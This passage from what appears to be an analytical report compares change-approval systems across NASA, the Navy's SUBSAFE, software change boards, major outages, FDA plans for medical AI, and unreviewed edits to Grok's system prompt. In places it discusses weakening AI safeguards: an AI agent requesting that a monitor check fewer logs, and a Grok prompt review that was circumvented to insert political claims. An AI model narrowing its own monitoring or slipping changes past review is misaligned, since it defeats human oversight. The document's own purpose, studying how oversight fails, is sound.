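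The other account stresses pressure from managers. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blamed the private caucus, which he considered an unethical way to decide. He had warned Thiokol in July 1985 that it might lose the motor contract if it did not solve the O-ring problem soon. Marshall's managers denied ordering a reversal. NASA officials said they had rejected the first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986).

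The two accounts explain different parts of what happened. Gradual acceptance explains why Marshall found a 53°F limit so surprising after years of tolerating damage. It does less to explain how Thiokol changed its recommendation in half an hour without a new test. Some form of pressure seems necessary to explain that, even if nobody gave an order. Someone outside the project who keeps referring to the original requirement can counter gradual acceptance, but resisting pressure takes a decision-maker who does not answer to the customer and is not responsible for the launch schedule.

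### What the Columbia board recommended

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The House Science Committee (2003) noted in a charter that the investigators gave NASA's culture and structure as much weight as the physical causes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found overconfident managers and engineers who deferred to cumbersome regulations instead of the fundamentals of safety. It had expected to find a far stronger safety organisation than the one the Rogers Commission had criticised.

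The board recommended a *technical authority*, an engineering body that owns the technical requirements and is independent of cost and schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte gave the reason in a FlightGlobal article by Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the list of duties reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would be the only body able to grant waivers of technical standards, and it would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly so that the shuttle programme could not cut its budget.

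Several of these duties would have mattered in 1986. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint and waived it, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready. His project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the programme manager's office received no reports of it from one flight to the next. Because no written rule covered joint temperature, Mulloy could say that the launch needed no waiver. An authority that checked readiness independently would have had a better chance of learning about the problem than one that only ruled on waivers, which might never have heard about it.

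Even so, the separation would not have been enough by itself. Hardy worked in Marshall's engineering directorate, not in Mulloy's project office, but he had managed the booster project himself in the 1970s, and he agreed with Mulloy's reading of the data. Independent engineers can share the assumptions of the people whose work they check, particularly after working with them for years.

NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, which took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control. The Return to Flight Task Group, an outside panel that checked NASA's response to the accident, judged in its report, carried by SpaceRef, that this met the board's intent. NASA's 2004 implementation plan also described a new Engineering and Safety Center, which would run independent tests and analyses for programmes across the agency. Some of those who reviewed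 the return to flight acknowledged the work on individual recommendations but argued, in critical observations also published by SpaceRef, that poor leadership had made the effort slower and more expensive than necessary.

### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a similar choice with Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts to the Moon and back. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight, the capsule's heat shield cracked and lost pieces of its charred surface in a way NASA had not expected. The shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to burn away gradually. Ground tests reproduced the damage. The capsule had skipped off the upper atmosphere before its final descent, which let gas build up inside the blocks and fracture them.

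For Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, NASA kept the same type of shield instead of replacing it. It changed the flight path to shorten the distance Orion could travel through the atmosphere, so that the shield would spend less time at the damaging temperatures. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and research engineer who had worked on heat shields, called this "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* (2026).

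Critics had reason to recall the O-rings, because NASA was again proposing to fly with a part that had behaved unexpectedly, relying on an analysis that the damage would stay tolerable. But the cases differed in important ways. NASA had now identified a mechanism and reproduced it in the laboratory, and it changed the flight to reduce the stress on the shield, whereas in 1986 it launched into conditions harsher than any it had experienced.

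Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026, and its four astronauts returned safely. The heat shield looked good in the first photographs, but the analyst Ken Kremer cautioned in WFTV's *Artemis II data analysis underway as NASA eyes next moon mission* (2026) that looks were "not sufficient" without X-rays and other measurements. In October, NASA reported that the shield had lost char in nine spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Engineers were still taking samples from the Artemis II shield.

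The result supports NASA's explanation, because the agency predicted before the flight that the shorter path would reduce the damage. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, which was Camarda's concern. If the crew had faced a 1 in 20 chance of dying, they would still have had a 19 in 20 chance of returning safely. The shuttle had flown 24 times with the faulty joint before Challenger. NASA's October account covers the engineering but not how its technical authorities weighed objections like his. For Artemis III, NASA has changed the shield itself, making the blocks more uniformly permeable so that gas can escape.

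### How the Navy divides the decision

Before the loss of Columbia, NASA had begun to compare its safety methods with those of the US Navy's submarine force. On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. The exact cause remains unknown. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy thinks a brazed pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, spray caused short circuits, and the reactor shut down. Ice then probably blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks, so the submarine could not rise.

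Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that this did not delay the vessel, and found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of all the joints would have been substandard. The schedule limited how far anyone followed up on these results.

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. It deals only with keeping water out of the submarine and enabling it to surface after an accident; other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Its baseline is a set of drawings and work records that the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair or modification must identify the work and the standard it has to meet, and the people who authorise, perform and certify the work must all sign. If the record is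 missing, the Navy treats the work as uncertified, however well the workers did it.

Sullivan described three offices that are organisationally independent of one another. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. The technical authority sets the technical standards, and only its designated experts can approve a departure from them. The safety and quality assurance office audits shipyards, contractors and Navy headquarters. A programme manager who wants to save time or money can therefore choose only among options that meet the standards or that the technical authority has accepted.

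Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea for trials, the technical authority and the safety office must both approve its certification package. The programme manager then presents it to a senior official, who must confirm that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent. At Thiokol, Mason could ask Lund to decide as a manager instead of an engineer because Lund was responsible for the engineering and was also one of the managers making the commercial decision. Under SUBSAFE, different people hold these roles. Boeing also lacked this separation, because the employees who acted for the regulator depended on the company for their careers.

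From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Between 1963 and Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and had not been certified under SUBSAFE. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 in those 40 years, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Showing that SUBSAFE caused the improvement is much harder, because submarine design, training and operations also changed a great deal over the century. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion. It may not have prevented some of the 16 earlier losses either, in which case the comparison exaggerates the programme's effect. The three-way split also cannot explain the whole record, because the Navy made the safety office independent only in September 1985, after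 22 years without losing a certified submarine.

The Navy made that change to strengthen compliance with SUBSAFE's requirements, a year after ordering an evaluation of the whole programme. The new office's audits then found discrepancies, and incidents involving certified components raised doubts about the quality of the work. In response, the Navy's chief engineer appointed a group of senior reviewers, who concluded that past success had bred complacency and that people had begun to treat standards as goals. Vaughan described the same drift at NASA, but the Navy found its own before losing another submarine. The Challenger accident added urgency to the Navy's review. Staff now attend annual training where they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

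SUBSAFE is more exposed to false records. For decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. The division of authority offers little protection against this, because the programme manager, the technical authority and the auditors may all rely on the same test certificate. A missing signature stops a certification, but a signed form with an invented result looks the same as a genuine one. Someone outside the foundry would have had to retest the steel to catch the fraud.

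## Software change advisory boards

Many organisations that run large computer systems have a *change advisory board*, a committee that reviews proposed changes to software and IT systems. They often do so to comply with the law. IT Revolution, a publisher of books on software management, says that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on company accounts), the payment-card industry's standards and the US Food and Drug Administration all require formal change management. Software companies have argued for years about whether these boards prevent failures, and they have collected more data on the question than most industries.

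### How a board works under ITIL

Most boards follow some version of ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. IT Process Maps' *Change Management* describes ITIL's three types of change. A *standard change* is a routine, low-risk change that follows a well-known procedure. The organisation approves the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it without a new assessment, much as medical regulators now approve some changes to AI devices in advance. An *emergency change* is one that staff must make immediately, for example to end a major outage. Everything else is a *normal change*. Organisations often grade normal changes by risk, sending major ones to the full board and letting a change manager approve the rest.

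A normal change starts with a form called a request for change. In Mojaloop's *Change management*, a procedure for a payments system, the requester completes the form with all the necessary information and justification, then attends the board's meeting to answer questions. According to Serena's *Change Advisory Boards and Approvals*, a change manager usually chairs the meeting, and the members are mostly other service managers, sometimes joined by customers or suppliers. Each member can approve or reject a request and comment in writing. Cisco places a technical review before the board's decision and a *post-implementation review* after the work, when staff check how the change turned out.

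Emergency changes go through a shorter approval process. ServiceNow's *Change types* describes widely used software in which a normal change needs two levels of approval, while an emergency change goes straight to the board for authorisation. BMC, another software supplier, says that a smaller group often decides on emergency changes and that documentation is not a priority.

ITIL never required every change to go to the board, but many organisations believed it did, according to ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*. The fourth edition tried to correct this by introducing the *change authority*, whoever has the power to authorise a particular kind of change. This can be a manager, a board, a colleague who reviews the work or an automated check. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, university guidance based on this edition, keeps the board as a source of expert advice on high-impact changes.

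### The evidence against boards

The main evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now run by Google. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported its early results in their book *Accelerate* (2018), which draws on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations. Respondents described how their teams worked and estimated four measures of performance: how often they released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed.

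Teams that needed approval from an outside body released less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered more slowly. External approval "had no correlation with change fail rate", according to the book as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*. Teams that relied on peer review or had no approval process performed better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no difference to performance.

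DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, a figure repeated in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says that the researchers again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. It suggests this is because board members far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and because a slow process leads teams to release larger batches less often, which makes each release riskier.

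DORA says its data support the second explanation, but this is hard to reconcile with the result in *Accelerate*. If boards lead to larger batches and larger batches fail more often, teams with boards should have had a higher failure rate. They did not, which fits the explanation only if the boards also stopped enough bad changes to offset the effect of larger batches.

Part of the finding is also close to true by definition. Time spent waiting for approval counts towards the time a change takes to reach users, so almost any approval step will make a team look slower. The failure rate is a better test of whether boards work, but a one-time survey of each team cannot show whether the board or the failures came first. DORA warns that organisations often respond to outages by adding approvals. If so, boards will be most common where failures were already frequent, which would hide any benefit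 they bring. The answers are also self-reported, and respondents may not know their true failure rate. People who resent their board may also rate everything else about their team's work poorly.

*The New Change Management*, a separate study by the research firm Forrester, reached a similar result. Effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, meaning that systems were running more of the time. Referring every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or failure rates. This evidence is also correlational, but two research programmes have now looked for a benefit from sending every change to a board and neither found one.

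### Whether this applies to safety-critical systems

The failure rate counts a five-minute outage the same as a catastrophe. A board that let through the usual number of small faults but stopped one disaster every ten years would look useless in these surveys. Web companies can also undo most bad changes within minutes, whereas Southern California Edison could not undo the installation of its steam generators. A change to an AI safeguard can be partly reversible. A developer that loosens a chatbot's filter can restore the old setting in seconds, but it cannot take back any dangerous instructions the chatbot has given in the meantime.

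The boards in the surveys also differ from the Navy's technical authority, which is made up of specialists. DORA's results are evidence against asking generalists to approve everything, but they provide little evidence about asking specialists to approve a few dangerous changes. DORA still recommends independent review, in which someone other than the author approves each change, and it recommends that teams identify high-risk changes early and give them more scrutiny. It criticizes boards partly because treating all changes equally leaves too little attention for the ones that need it.

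Some changes never reach a board. At Swedbank, a large Swedish bank, one change bypassed the approval process and "none of the bank's control mechanisms" caught it, according to sysdesign-wiki.

### Peer review, automated tests, staged release and rollback

DORA recommends replacing most of the board's work with *peer review*, in which another developer reads each change and approves it on the platform where the team keeps its code. The platform records the comments and approvals as evidence for auditors. Automated tests run on every change. The board stays on to coordinate teams, improve the process and settle large trade-offs, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner.

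After approval, the alternative relies on a *staged release*, in which the company gives a change to a small group of users first and widens the group only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, a *rollback* returns everyone to the previous version. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, releases its software to its own employees first, then to customers who use it free, then to a growing share of its other customers. The team responsible for each service decides in advance which measurements count as failure, and the system automatically reverses the release if it detects them.

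Staged release makes it harder to win approval by argument alone, because even if a developer insists that a change is harmless, it still has to pass the first stage. But staged release catches only the problems that the team measures. A crash shows up within seconds, but if a new classifier misses one kind of request for help with a weapon, and only a few people a month make such requests, the early stages will probably look normal.

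### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong at the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new code for its order router, the system that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to track when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

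Over several days from 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

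A board would probably have approved this change, since the new code worked properly on all seven servers that had it. Knight did not verify the deployment, and the SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the loss.

Staged release and rollback did not help either. Knight had installed the code in stages, but orders of the new kind did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal the problem. Then, while trying to stop the flood of orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them too, and they began to run it as well. Rolling back is safe only if the old version can handle current conditions.

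Knight had also received a warning before the market opened that morning, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after an exercise. It had fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

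### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. In July 2024 it had one release procedure for program code and a looser one for updates to the patterns the program uses to recognise attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes both procedures. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the program, used them internally, and then released them to early adopters before other customers. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Pattern updates went through an automatic validator and then to customers' machines without staging, and customers had no such choice. CrowdStrike classed these updates as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

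The difference had a good reason. Attackers change their methods quickly, so a detection pattern that arrives weeks late is of little use. But a faulty pattern could still crash the computer, and at 04:09 UTC on 19 July CrowdStrike sent out an update that did. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed, so Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand.

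CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature added in February. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. In every test, and in the first four updates that used the feature, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing input. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had passed the pattern because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

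The mismatch was therefore in the program code, which had been through the stricter procedure, so extending the same tests to pattern updates might not have caught it. Releasing the update in stages would have exposed the fault on a few machines. CrowdStrike said it had released the July patterns partly because the earlier ones had caused no trouble, but those had not tested the 21st field. The company has since introduced staged release for pattern updates and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

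### Cloudflare, 2025

Sixteen months later Cloudflare had a similar gap. It released its software in careful stages, but configuration changes reached its whole network within seconds.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that builds a file for the company's bot detector then began to return duplicate rows, which doubled the file's size (Cloudflare, 2025). The file exceeded a limit in the software that routes customers' traffic, and the software failed. Visitors to many websites saw error pages from 11:28 UTC, and most traffic did not recover until 14:30.

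The engineers were making the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time. But the system rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent each version to the whole network at once. Each version was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept failing and recovering, and staff at first suspected an attack. The gradual rollout had not limited the damage and had made the cause harder to find.

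On 5 December another configuration change, made to protect customers from a newly discovered software vulnerability, interrupted service to 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledged that neither change had gone through the gates the company uses for software, and noted that near-instant release is "rarely necessary". By May 2026, according to *Code Orange* (2026), most internal configuration changes went out progressively, and the system could reverse them automatically.

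CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both scrutinized code changes more than configuration changes, although a configuration change could do just as much harm. Many AI safeguards are also configuration, including the score at which a classifier blocks a message and the written instructions that steer a chatbot. xAI changed its chatbot's instructions in 2025, with embarrassing results.

### When AI writes the changes

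Peer review works only if colleagues have time to read each other's code, and AI coding tools have greatly increased the amount of code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A *pull request* is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can review before it takes effect, and merging it means accepting it. The company did not limit how much its staff could use AI tools.

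The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company made up the shortfall mainly with automated review.

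| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, roughly nine times as many went unreviewed as before. Nearly all the decline in human review was in reviews with a written comment, the kind most likely to involve careful reading. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

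This did not obviously damage the software. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that their measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that has become harder to maintain. Reviewers still scrutinised AI-written work. Among changes from the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, those written by AI received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after a person first looked at them.

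The study covers one company that is unusually enthusiastic about AI, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. But the conditions for it are common. DORA's 2025 report, which the study cites, put the use of AI tools among developers at 90 per cent and associated it with faster delivery and less stable software. The reversal rate in the company's logs was flat by contrast, though a survey and a single company's records could easily disagree.

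For AI safeguards, the danger is that a significant change will look routine. An AI agent's request that a monitor check fewer logs may be a few lines long and may reach someone who has dozens more to approve. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of which code people have stopped reading.

At Cloudflare, an AI reviewer compares every change with the company's written engineering rules, and any change that seems to break one goes to a person for additional review. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if the rules cover what matters. However, a harmful change that breaks no written rule would not trigger the additional review, and if similar models write and review the code, they may well miss the same mistakes.

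## Pre-approved changes to medical AI devices

In the United States, a company that sells a medical device containing an AI model can get approval for future changes to the model. It describes the changes in a *predetermined change control plan*, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews as part of an application to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. IT departments treat standard changes similarly, except that they approve their own procedures. The NRC proposed a similar approach in 2026, in which it would approve a validation programme instead of each new method.

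### Why a single approval is not enough

For most devices, US rules require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly alters what the device is for. Retraining a diagnostic model will often meet this test, because retraining is meant to change how well the device performs.

Reviews are slow compared with the pace of software development. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Most took the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The median time from submission to clearance was 151 days on this route and 372 days on the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device. A company that retrained its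 model every three months would often have the next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans such delays could keep useful updates from patients.

Leaving a model unchanged can also be unsafe, because it can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients.

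### The law and the guidance

Congress provided the legal basis for pre-approved changes in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a company needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes.

Section 515C also limits gradual drift. When the FDA judges whether a new device is equivalent to an existing one, it must compare the new device with the version it cleared, not a version the company later changed under a plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. Under 10 CFR 50.59, by contrast, each change a nuclear licensee makes on its own authority becomes part of the baseline for the next change.

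FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the details below come from that text. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, and Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes a similar structure in the reissued version. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, a companion document for all types of device, was still a draft in May 2026.

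The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the Act, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should achieve. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from other scanners, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The company must state whether people or software will make each change, how often, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. According to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, commenters had asked the agency to allow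 more types of change.

The *modification protocol* describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company must keep its test data separate from its training data and fix the acceptance criteria in advance. It should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If it compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a drop of two percentage points each time, performance could fall by ten points over five updates. The protocol also covers how the company will inform users and monitor the device after release.

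In the *impact assessment*, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how its tests will control the risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The review of the 737 MAX found that aviation's changed product rule handled such cumulative effects poorly.

### What needs a new submission

A company usually needs a new submission if it wants to make a significant change that its plan does not list, or to make a listed change by a different method. The FDA gives hypothetical examples:

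| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while preserving sensitivity | Claiming to predict a patient's deterioration before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different way of establishing the correct answer |

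In the first example, the monitor gains its predictive ability as a by-product of authorised retraining. The company still cannot advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

Changes to the plan itself generally need FDA authorisation too, so a company cannot lower an inconvenient threshold on its own.

### When a retrained classifier misses its threshold

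Another of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and flags suspicious X-rays for a radiologist to read first. The plan lets the company retrain the model to raise its *sensitivity*, the share of misplaced tubes it detects. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original model detects 85 per cent and the plan requires 90.

The company collects new X-rays, sets some aside for testing and retrains the model on the rest. If the new model reaches 90 per cent with the required statistical confidence and meets the other criteria, the company updates the label, informs users, records the change and releases the model without having to ask the FDA.

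Suppose the new model reaches only 88 per cent. Under the plan, the company must record the failure and keep the old model in use, even though the new one is better and someone at the company could reasonably argue for releasing it. The company can still make that argument to the FDA in a new submission, which people with no stake in the product will judge.

The FDA allows a retest if the company investigates and finds that the failure's cause was unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file might qualify. This is sensible, but the company is investigating itself, and anyone there who wants the change has a reason to find an excuse. If an inadequate model had a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts would give it a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once.

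### An update to an authorised device

Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report how its maker, IMVARIA, updated the software under a plan. The paper lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations. The new version adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and breathing test result. If the breathing test result is missing, the software uses only the original model.

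The update's sensitivity had to be significantly above 30 per cent, and its *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly classifies, significantly above 80 per cent. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, neither figure could be more than 10 percentage points lower than before the update. The last column below gives roughly how many correct results were needed to clear the 30 and 80 per cent thresholds, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level.

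| Correct results | Original | Updated | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease (83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | 33 |
| Patients without it (217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | 184 |

The update passed. For sensitivity, the fixed threshold was stricter than the 10-point margin, since it allowed the update to miss only one more patient than the original had. A fixed threshold also stays the same however many updates follow.

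The improvement was small enough to be due to chance, although the plan did not require the new version to be better. A more serious limitation is that IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients it had used to validate the original. This made the comparison direct, and none of these patients were in the training data. But developers who reuse a test set can gradually learn what succeeds on it, and the FDA asks companies how they will prevent this. The patients' data also came from studies run between 2005 and 2018, so the results are weaker evidence about performance on today's scanners.

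### How common the plans are, and how good

Almarie and colleagues found plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. Fifteen of these were in radiology. The share may be low partly because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until that December, after companies had submitted almost all of these devices. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

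Almarie and colleagues recorded whether each device had a plan, but not how strict the plan was. Outsiders usually have little basis for judging that. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity. The FDA recommends that companies publish a summary of their planned changes, tests and performance requirements, but they can withhold trade secrets.

### The European Union's version

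The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, exempts planned changes from the new conformity assessment that a high-risk system will need after a *substantial modification*. High-risk systems in the 2024 text include many medical devices. A substantial modification is a change made after a system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act states that changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

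The main difference is who agrees to the plan. In the United States, the FDA must authorise it. Under the EU Act, an independent body assesses some high-risk systems, but providers assess many others themselves and so can in effect write their own exemptions, although authorities can check these later. The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the system will remain compliant, but it does not itself require a comparison with the original version.

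### Approving changes nobody has seen

The FDA authorises a plan before the retrained model exists, so its reviewers can examine the proposed data, methods and thresholds, but not the results. A model could later pass every test and still fail on a type of patient who barely appears in the test data. The FDA does not intend to re-examine the adequacy of changes made under the plan when the company next applies for something else.

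One reply is that reviewers rely heavily on test results even in an ordinary submission, since nobody can predict a neural network's errors by reading its code. A plan sets the tests before the company knows which threshold would suit it. The principles in FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* also limit plans to specific changes within the device's original purpose, and call for ways to detect changes that fail their criteria and to stop or reverse them.

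This is a good answer for the feeding-tube software, because experts can determine which tubes were misplaced and count how many of those the model missed. But it does not replace an independent check of the results before release. It also depends on the FDA having chosen adequate tests. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the agency is still developing methods for evaluating updated models.

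An AI developer could set similar thresholds for a classifier that blocks harmful requests. It would need to renew the tests more often, because people who want a chatbot's help with a weapon will look for wording that the classifier misses, whereas lung disease does not adapt to avoid detection by Fibresolve.

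## Changes to AI models already in use at xAI and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on his social network, X. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Neither company needed outside approval for the changes it made to its chatbot in 2025. Both reviewed changes internally, and both later published accounts of how a bad change got through.

A developer can change a chatbot by training the model further or by editing its *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Further training takes considerable work and produces a new version that staff can test. A system prompt is written in ordinary language, so anyone with access can edit it, and the edit affects every conversation as soon as it goes live. Such an edit is easy to treat as configuration, like the updates that caused the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures. But deleting one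 sentence can remove a safeguard, such as an instruction to refuse certain requests.

### Unreviewed edits to Grok, February and May 2025

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said that the employee had thought it would help, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the edit once people pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". The edit reached the public because one person could publish it alone, though unfamiliarity with xAI's culture may explain why the employee made it.

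Users caught the February edit because xAI let them see Grok's prompt, whereas the next edit showed up in Grok's answers. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X, and Grok began inserting unfounded claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but admitted that the process "was circumvented in this incident". It did not say who was responsible or how they got round the review.

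xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code along with its history of changes, so that the public could comment on every edit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), it also promised extra checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt. The third remedy, described in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, was a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

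### Retired instructions return, July 2025

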